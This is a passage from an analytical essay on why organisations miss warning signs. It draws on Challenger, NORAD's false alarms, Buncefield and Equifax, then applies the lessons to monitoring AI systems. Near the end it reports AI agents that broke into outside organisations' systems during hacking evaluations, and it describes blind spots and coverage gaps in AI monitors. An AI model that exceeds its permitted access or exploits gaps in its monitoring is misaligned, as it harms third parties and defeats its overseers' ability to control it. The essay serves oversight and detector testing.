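A rule with more than two outcomes would reduce the conflict. The old choice was between banning the user, which does nothing about any danger the person poses, and calling the police. When a threat is credible but not imminent, a company could have a threat assessment specialist read the conversations within a day, review the case again after a month, and watch for a new account in the meantime. The company would have to keep the conversations longer, which would also reduce users' privacy, but the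 police would visit far fewer people.

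## Why organisations grow used to warning signs

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff worked out that its test agents were moving through the company's internal network, and they let the run continue. Inquiries into older disasters also often find that people had noticed signs of danger and the organisation had carried on. Sociologists and political scientists have tried to explain this since the 1970s. They disagree about whether an organisation can learn to take such signs seriously, and most of their evidence comes from cases that ended badly.

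### Turner and the years before a disaster

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiry reports on three disasters. In 1966 a coal tip slid onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people. In 1968 an express train hit a heavy road transporter on a level crossing at Hixon in England, and in 1973 a fire destroyed the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. Turner expanded this analysis in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

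Barry Turner's account starts at a time when everything seems normal, and people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict these beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing them or understanding what they mean. *Barry Turner*, an article on his work, explains that a precipitating event finally exposes a gap in defences that people had thought secure.

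Events go unnoticed for so long because people also rely on shared beliefs to decide where to look. Turner found that the organisations had dismissed complaints from outsiders, and that "decoy" problems had drawn attention away from the real one. At Aberfan, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school three years before the slide. But residents believed the danger came from the finest, wettest waste. They were reassured when the Board agreed to stop tipping it there, even though the rest of the tip remained on top of a spring.

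If Turner is right, investigators of a disaster should find odd events going back months or years, some noticed by outsiders. A disaster without such a history would count against his theory. So would equally long histories of odd events in organisations that never had a disaster, but Turner studied only disasters and could not check this.

### How Challenger's damage became acceptable

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in detail the warning signs that preceded the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Each of its two booster rockets was built in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings.

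It did so on the shuttle's second flight, and the engineers had to decide what that meant. The table shows how their answer changed.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded the first ring in one joint | They blamed the putty that shielded the rings, and changed how they applied it |
| February 1984 | Erosion again | In tests, a ring had sealed even with deeper erosion |
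| January 1985 | Gas had got past the first ring | The second ring had held |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, gas had burned through the first ring and eroded the second | NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived it for every later flight |

By 1986, NASA was accepting O-ring damage that would have alarmed the same engineers in 1981. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A signal of danger appeared, engineers reviewed it, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At each review they compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design. Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that even the worst erosion had not caused a failure, so NASA worked on the problem without urgency and kept expanding the bounds of acceptable risk.

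Before Challenger's last flight, seven shuttle flights had landed safely with heat damage to the O-rings in the joints between booster sections. These landings were weak evidence of safety. If such damage had a 10% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, seven safe landings in a row would still happen 48% of the time. But each landing seemed to confirm the engineers' explanation, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that their repeated fixes appeared to work.

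Before the Challenger accident, gas had eroded one of the shuttle's O-rings to a depth of about a third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so NASA's analysis claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this. He argued that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint they sealed.

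Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed its procedures, contrary to the simpler story that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under pressure to launch. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises her conclusion that the mistake came from conforming to norms rather than breaking them. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she said that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation.

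Her theory predicts that the records will show small, openly documented steps, each defended by ordinary reasoning. Records of one sudden relaxation, or of managers who privately thought the launch reckless, would have counted against it. The documents fit her account well, but they also show that some people had not grown used to the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his management in writing that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe and kill people. Normalisation describes NASA's official decisions better than it describes individual engineers' beliefs, and it doesn't explain why his warning had so little effect.

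### The flights left out of the comparison

Cold makes rubber stiff and slow to seal. The January 1985 flight, in which gas got past the first ring, was the coldest until then, with joints at 53°F. In a briefing afterwards, Thiokol acknowledged that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might leak too, but judged this acceptable.

A year later, the forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was 22°F. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that 34 people in three places prepared for a telephone conference that evening. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, arguing among other things that a flight at 75°F had also leaked. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

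The introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) uses that conference as an example of judging a trend from part of the data. The participants had considered only the flights with damage. NASA had recovered and examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and grouping all of those flights by temperature shows a different trend.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged O-rings | Damaged rings per damaged flight | Damaged rings per flight |
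|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Looking only at damaged flights gives the fifth column, where the warmest flights look worst. Temperature mainly affected whether a flight had any damage at all, which can't be seen without the 16 undamaged flights. All 16 took place at 66°F or above. The seven damaged flights included the four coldest, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time if temperature made no difference. According to a reanalysis by Jackson, Thiokol left out the undamaged flights because it assumed they provided no useful information.

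Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve to the full record. It gives the probability p that any one of the six main O-rings suffers heat damage when the joint is at t degrees Fahrenheit:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156t))

At 60°F, the chance of damage to each ring is 14%, or fewer than one damaged ring per flight on average. At 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, it is 82%, or about five rings out of six. Allowing for the chance that the second ring would hold if the first was damaged, they estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited until it was 60°F.

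The 13% is much less certain than the trend. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the step from 53°F down to 31°F an enormous extrapolation, and Jackson's 95% intervals for a similar temperature run from one damaged ring to all six. The statistician Michael Lavine pointed out in 1991 that other curves can fit the data from the 23 flights about as well and give very different estimates at 31°F. But NASA did not need a precise figure to choose between waiting for warmer weather and launching at 22 degrees colder than ever before, with a trend toward more damage at lower temperatures.

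NASA was also poorly placed to ask for such an analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to estimating risks as probabilities, and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." Thiokol's engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts. The data they needed existed, but nobody had compiled it before that night.

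### Can an organisation be too complex to run safely?

Turner and Vaughan described warnings that people could in principle have understood. Charles Perrow, whose theory began with Three Mile Island, was more interested in accidents that operators cannot understand as they happen. In a system with many interacting parts, two or more small failures can combine in a way that neither designers nor trainers anticipated. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly and with little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are an inescapable part of the system, even though they may be rare.

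Alarms and backups are also parts of the system, so they too can combine with other parts in unexpected ways. Perrow therefore expected serious accidents to continue in complex, tightly coupled systems whatever their managers did. A very long run without such an accident would be evidence against him, but even decades of safe operation do not refute him, because he allowed that these accidents may be rare. He also rated systems' complexity and coupling by judgement. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* suggests that many health-care organisations are complex enough to meet his description but that only hospitals are also tightly coupled, and another reader could easily classify them differently.

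Perrow did not count the Challenger disaster as a normal accident, because a single part failed in a way that engineers had warned about. He blamed the pressure to launch and the people with the power to apply it.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley began studying organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow's theory would suggest, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power plant. They found crews that trained constantly, checked each other's work, and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decisions, regardless of rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the attitude behind this as a preoccupation with failure. In a much-repeated example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers diverted the aircraft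 in the air to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor in a ceremony.

In an organisation like this, small problems should produce many reports and few accidents. If organisations with these habits failed as often as similar ones without them, that would be evidence against the high-reliability school. Its researchers mostly did not make that comparison, because they chose organisations for their good records and then described what they found. An aircraft carrier also has more slack than it seems to, since a pilot who misses the deck can usually go round again. *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticises both schools and proposes a systems approach to safety instead.

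### Sagan's test and the false warnings at NORAD

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces, a case that should have favoured the high-reliability school. Leaders cared intensely about preventing an accident, the forces had disciplined staff and money for backups, and no accidental war had occurred. If the records still showed serious trouble, that would support Perrow's theory.

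Sagan found records of false alarms in formerly classified files. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin, the alarm there ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida, because someone was running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came into view.

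Test data caused a far larger false warning 17 years later. NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. On 9 November 1979 a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, at the Pentagon, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that this warning, unlike earlier false ones, showed the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

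The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reproduces many of the documents on these false warnings. During one of them, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Software for testing the computers had reached the live display, but NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce exactly how. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received one because funds were lacking.

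It is unclear how seriously NORAD took the warning. Its officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had considered it very probably false almost from the start. But the National Security Archive later reported that, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The officers who briefed Hart had good reason to stress how quickly they had recognised the warning as false.

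#### June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack as well.

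*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains how officers recognised the error within minutes. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and command posts were shown different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. When engineers ran the system in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, they reproduced the false attack, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

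The engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to confirm that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see what it was sending. The false warning came from a safeguard, the kind of interaction that Perrow's theory predicts.

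Kimball (2019) also gives this June date for the telephone call in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Robert Gates dated the call to November 1979 in his memoirs. The June date fits better with a call at three in the morning.

#### What NORAD learned

NORAD learned from these failures. Fighters had taken off in November, but none did in June. After the June failures, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and added a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the crews. NORAD also got its separate test site. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, concluded that the November and June failures could have been prevented.

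But officials were slow to draw wider conclusions. Sagan argued that they blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape and so avoided asking what was wrong with the organisation. Test data had already caused a false warning in 1962, but NORAD separated testing from live warning only after test data caused another. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that false events were still occurring.

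People who studied the incidents also disagreed about how dangerous they had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way come close to nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people caught the machines' error. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater were probably right about June, since a launch would have needed many more decisions by senior people. But they took a safe outcome as proof that the safeguards were adequate, much as NASA had with the O-rings. The same warnings during a crisis, or on a day when the Soviet Union really was testing missiles, might have led to a different response.

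Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory had fared better. That seems right about where the false warnings came from and the limits of what NORAD learned. The high-reliability school better explains why the warnings went no further, because several trained crews compared independent sources and telephoned each other before doing anything irreversible. Those calls also suggest that the system was less tightly coupled than Perrow's theory requires, at least in its early stages.

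La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He wrote that his group had described what it takes to run dangerous systems well, and had never claimed that anyone could do so indefinitely without an accident. This is a fair account of their fieldwork, but it means that a near miss could refute few of the school's claims. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, because a supporter can count every false warning in its favour and explain the absence of war by luck.

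### The trouble with learning from disasters

Everyone who studies Challenger knows how the flight ended, so their judgement of the warnings is open to hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the description alone. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, with a different outcome for each group.

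In Fischhoff's study, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and students rated the reported outcome as more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect was the same whether or not the reported outcome was true. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory gave more importance to a sentence about British officers learning caution after their defeats.

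In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, students tried to guess the answers of others who had not known the outcome, and the average effect was 8.7 points. An investigator who tries to judge fairly what NASA's managers could have seen has much the same task.

*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on hindsight bias. Direct repetitions of the 1975 study have had less consistent results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failures. One of the failures, a Brazilian study of 431 people reported by Seda and colleagues in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference, though a pooled analysis showed a small effect. The two failures may not be independent, since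 both also studied depressive symptoms and their summaries are worded almost identically. The bias probably exists, but its size seems to depend heavily on the material.

Hindsight bias weakens the case studies but doesn't invalidate them, so its size matters. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. If an investigator decides after an accident that the warnings had made it 60% likely, halving the odds brings the estimate down to 43%, which would still have justified stopping. The correction could be larger for a disaster that has been on television for weeks.

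A more serious problem is that the inquiries lack a comparison group. Suppose 20 inquiries into 20 disasters all find that someone ignored a warning. This would be strong evidence that ignoring warnings is dangerous if only 10% of similar organisations without a disaster had also ignored them, but almost no evidence if 90% had. That percentage is usually unknown, because projects that end well are rarely investigated. NASA had formally accepted the risk of failure in hundreds of other shuttle parts, most of which never hurt anyone.

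According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD officers held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about events such as a changed sensor position, and 147 about detections that might have been a threat. They raised only four cases to the next level (GAO counts the 6 June incident as a fifth). Staff dismissed almost all odd signals, and were right to. But none of the signals was a real attack, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the same officers would have recognised one. Hart and Goldwater raised this concern, asking whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

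Some of the findings hold up against both objections. The O-ring record includes a comparison group, the 16 undamaged flights. Thiokol's engineers had raised the issue of temperature before the launch, so it was not picked out in hindsight. Vaughan's claim that NASA's standard moved is also safe, because it rests on documents written before the accident. Her larger claim, that such movement leads to disaster, is less secure. It gained some support in 2003, seven years after her book, when insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and fatally damaged its wing. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and that NASA had come to treat this as routine. However, Columbia is also a case chosen because it ended badly.

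A simple calculation also shows the danger of a moving standard. Suppose an operator compares each month's error rate with the previous month's and accepts any rise of up to a tenth. A rate that starts at 2.0% can reach 4.3% in eight months without breaking the rule. If the operator also keeps its original limit and requires a signed reason for changing it, the rise becomes visible within a month or two.

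Organisations would have to collect the missing evidence about ignored warnings themselves. NORAD's computers and communications equipment had been sending out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but before June 1980 nobody recorded when. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier view might. A reviewer who closes an alert could therefore write down the reason, the estimated chance that the alert is real, and what later finding would reopen the case. After a few hundred closed alerts, the organisation could compare those estimates with what happened, including the cases where ignoring the alert was right.

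## Detectors that were broken, switched off or looking elsewhere

A broken detector looks the same as a working one when nothing is going wrong, because neither sends alerts. A bank can therefore keep careful notes on every alert it closes and still not notice that a detector has failed. How easily staff can spot the failure depends mainly on how often alerts normally arrive.

If a working detector raises alerts at random at an average rate r, the probability that it raises none in a time t is e^(−rt), while a broken detector never raises any. The vendor's classifier in the earlier example raised about 10,000 alerts a day, or one every nine seconds, so five minutes without an alert would almost certainly mean that it had failed. A detector that averages one alert a year has a 92% chance of raising none in a given month, so a month without alerts multiplies the odds that it has failed by only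 about 1.09. Alarms reserved for rare and serious events are therefore the most likely to fail unnoticed. The one use of false alerts is to show that the detector is running.

When a detector raises no alerts, it may be broken or it may have found nothing. Staff who understand it know which part to inspect and don't have to wait for an alert, but staff who don't understand it can judge it only by its output, which is the same in both cases.

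### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room, with three alarms set at increasing heights. Above these, an independent switch was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a separate alarm. The gauge and the switch both failed, according to *Buncefield*, a 2011 account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulated major industrial hazards in England and Wales.

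At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck at a level below all three alarms, so none of them could sound. The supervisors normally relied on these alarms to know when a tank was getting full. Petrol kept flowing in, the independent switch did not operate, and at 5:37 the tank began to overflow through its roof vents. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors when the flow later rose to 900. Even at the lower rate, about 1,400 cubic metres would have arrived after the gauge stuck and before the overflow began, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity.

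Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed a white cloud spreading from the tank and warned the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the nearby industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

#### The gauge that kept sticking

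The gauge had stuck 14 times, or about once a week, since the tank came back into use on 31 August after maintenance. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times the depot called in its contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. Each quick fix made the display work again, so supervisors often did not record the fault, and the operations manager did not know how frequent it was.

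A level reading that stays flat while a tank is filling should look suspicious. But another site controlled the pipeline feeding the tank, and the supervisors at Buncefield could not see whether it was running or how fast. Their only screen for the gauges showed one tank fully at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack with four others. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

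The supervisors knew that the system was unreliable. They had brought a small alarm clock into the control room and sometimes used it to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. One of them had asked for a back-up to the independent switch.

#### The padlock

The switch had a lever that let staff test it without filling the tank to the top. The lever had three positions.

| Lever | Effect on the switch at Tank 912 |
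|---|---|
| Raised | Sets off the alarm, as if petrol had reached the switch |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The lowered position existed because customers could also install the switch to detect a low level, and would then test it by lowering the lever. That position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests, but the switch's maker, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear to Motherwell, which installed the switch in July 2004. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, so they left it off. After the periodic tests, the lever either stayed in the disabling position or was free to drop into it.

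The tests therefore gave false reassurance. A tester raised the lever, the alarm sounded, and the switch passed. If the lever dropped after the test, the switch stopped working, but it would presumably pass the next test because someone would raise the lever again. Anyone who knew what the lever did could have seen the fault by looking at it.

The depot's screen showed a red emergency "stop" button for the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank for about three months until the new switch arrived. Independent auditors checked whether the depot had safety systems, but not whether the systems worked or staff used them.

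TAV later added a pin to stop the lever from dropping below horizontal. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, told other sites to check TAV's switches in its *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, which it amended in June 2010 to cover more models. A vendor that sells the same AI monitor to hundreds of customers can spread a hidden fault in the same way, and customers who compare results will find only that none of their monitors has raised an alarm.

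### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that authenticates a machine and expires on a set date, to read encrypted traffic. When the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected.

On 13 May 2017 attackers began taking data through an Equifax website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) describes how they sent commands and removed data over encrypted connections, so that their activity blended in with normal traffic. They ran about 9,000 database queries over about 76 days. On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate on a device that inspected network traffic. The device started inspecting encrypted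 traffic again, and the administrator saw signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the website offline the next day. By the company's final count, the breach had exposed the data of 148 million people.

Official reports differ on how long the device had been unable to read encrypted traffic. According to GAO, the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months. Different end dates may explain part of the gap, but adding the length of the attack to GAO's figure gives only about 12 and a half months. GAO relied on Equifax officials for its information about the certificate. The committee's staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees, so their figure may be more reliable. By either figure, the device could not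 read encrypted traffic at any point in the attack.

The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring important parts of its business. Equifax needed a list of everything its detectors depended on, with an expiry date and a responsible person for each item.

Another detector had failed two months before the attack began. The attackers got in through a known flaw in software called Apache Struts. Equifax scanned its network for the flaw in March, about a week after the public warning, but the scan missed it on the dispute website. An empty scan result looks the same whether the network is safe or the scanner is checking the wrong place. Staff could have tested the scanner on a machine they knew had the flaw.

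The inspection device also shows why designers need to decide what happens when a detector cannot do its job. If the device had blocked the traffic it could not read, the dispute website would have stopped working and someone would probably have renewed the certificate within hours. But blocking traffic also denies honest customers the service. OpenAI accepted this kind of drawback when it designed Control Room so that models stop if the central service fails. The bank could compromise by letting clients submit applications while the detector is down but not letting the agent approve them.

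### How often to test a detector

Regular tests limit how long a hidden failure can last. Let λ be the rate at which a detector fails and T the time between tests. If failures happen at random, a detector that passed its last test is dead a time t later with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Averaged over the interval, the chance that it is dead when needed is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) ≈ λT/2

The approximation has a simple explanation. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT, and on average the failure happens halfway through the interval, so it stays hidden for half of it. For a detector that fails once in ten years on average, the results are:

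| Time between tests | Approximate chance it is dead | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One year | 5% | 4.8% |
| Five years | 25% | 21% |

The approximation is less accurate for long intervals because it ignores the fact that a detector that is already dead can't fail again.

A second detector reduces the risk considerably, but only if it works. Buncefield's gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days. If it took six hours to free each time, it was out of action about 3.4% of the time. With an independent switch that was out of action 5% of the time, the tank would have had neither detector for about one hour in 600. Because the switch was permanently disabled, the tank had no protection whenever the gauge stuck, which on the same assumption was about one hour in 30. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that each detector's faults made the depot more dependent on the other,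 and that managers never looked at the two together.

The formula also holds only if each test leaves the detector working. Suppose one test in ten ends with the lever down, and it stays down until the next test. With yearly testing, the switch would be out of action about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if testers always restored the lever. Monthly testing would reduce this only to about 10%, because each extra test is another chance to leave the lever down. Having a second person check the lever after each yearly test would reduce the downtime more than testing monthly.

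Tests also have to be able to find the fault. Raising the lever at Buncefield tested the alarm circuit but not whether the tank's floating lid would lift a weight and trigger the switch. Suppose a yearly test can detect four-fifths of the ways a detector fails, and the remaining faults stay hidden until someone replaces the detector after ten years. The faults the test can find would leave the detector broken about 4% of the time, and the hidden faults about 9%. Monthly testing would almost eliminate the 4% but leave the 9% unchanged.

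### Planting known cases

AI detectors can fail without any visible sign. If a vendor changes the format of its logs, for example, an AI model that reviews transcripts might receive empty ones and grade them all as harmless. Operators can test for this by planting a known case. A bank's fraud team, for instance, can submit a forged payslip under an invented name and check whether it triggers an alert.

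To check only whether the detector is running, the bank needs one obvious forgery, which it can submit automatically every hour. If the detector breaks down twice a year, it would be broken without anyone knowing for about one hour a year in total with hourly checks, and about 30 days with monthly checks. The forgery has to be one that a working detector always catches. If a working detector missed it one time in ten, hourly checks would produce three misses in a row by chance about eight times a year, and staff would soon stop taking misses seriously.

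Measuring how good the detector is takes many more cases, and harder ones. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n planted cases is (1−m)^n. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the detector catches all of 60 forgeries, the upper limit on its miss rate is 5% at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 300, the limit is 1%. A single miss among 60 raises the limit to about 8%.

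The rule requires independent cases that resemble the real ones. Three hundred payslips made from one template are little more than one test repeated 300 times, so the bank should vary the employer, the layout and the type of forgery, and preferably have several people make the payslips.

A planted case should enter the system where real ones do. If the fraud team gives its payslips directly to the classifier, the test will not reveal that the bank's mobile app has stopped sending files to the classifier. Similarly, a mock attack in unencrypted traffic might well have triggered an alert at Equifax and reassured everyone. The bank must also ensure that nobody lends money to an invented client, so the payments system needs a list of planted cases, but the detector and the people who review its alerts should not have it. NORAD's false warnings of 1979 and 1980 show what can happen when people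 mistake test data for real data.

The bank's planted cases test only the kinds of failure that someone thought of. Suppose 70% of real forgeries are of kinds the fraud team knows, and the detector catches 99% of those but only 20% of the rest. The bank would measure a sensitivity of 99% from its planted cases, but the true figure would be 75%. Planting more cases of the same kinds would only make the bank more confident in the wrong number. It can narrow the gap by asking outsiders to invent forgeries without telling them what the detector looks for, and by adding to the planted cases every forgery that turns up through loan losses or telephone checks.

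### Activity that nobody was monitoring

A detector that passes all these tests will still miss anything that happens outside its coverage. When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic did not know that its own models had done something similar. It then began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, suspended all such evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

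Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model each gained access to a real organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice system and find hidden text. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards for the evaluation.

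The victims were not a reliable backup for detecting intrusions. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion into its own systems, but *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed theirs.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that six were involved, four of which affected the same organisation, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). Spot checks would probably have missed them. A random 5% sample would have had only a 26% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance would have required checking about 55,000 runs. Searching all the records, however, took about two days. Anthropic had held the evidence since the spring, but nobody had looked for it.

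Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many such incidents the search would miss, so there may have been more than three. Anthropic could measure how many it misses by mixing transcripts of invented intrusions in with the real transcripts and repeating the search.

A simple rule might have caught these incidents when they happened. Any internet contact from an exercise that is supposed to be sealed off should trigger an alert, whatever the model is doing and why. To apply the rule, Anthropic would have needed the network records from the other company's test environment. Responsibility for the safeguards was split between companies, as it was at Buncefield, where the depot relied on its contractor and the contractor relied on the manufacturer. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

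An alert for any outside contact would not work everywhere. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so such an alert would have gone off constantly. A detector in that test would have had to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones.

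Even an AI company can have a long gap in its routine monitoring. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The table compares these delays with those at OpenAI.

| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed | What was not monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Hacking exercises in another company's test environment |
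| Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | Over eleven months | Disclosed in August 2026 | Anthropic | Activity the classifiers should have covered |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face | A hacking evaluation on which OpenAI was not running its newer monitors |
| OpenAI's research model reaches an outside chatbot | September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitors | Nothing; the monitors covered this run |

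The contrast between months and minutes suggests that coverage matters a lot, though four cases at two companies are too few to measure how much. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, so typical delays are probably longer than those it shows.

Because both companies had removed safeguards for these evaluations, the activity most likely to cause harm was among the least protected. A company that reports its coverage as a share of all activity can easily hide this gap. Suppose hacking evaluations make up 1% of a company's AI use but 90% of the dangerous actions. If its monitors examine everything else, it can truthfully claim 99% coverage while missing 90% of the dangerous actions.

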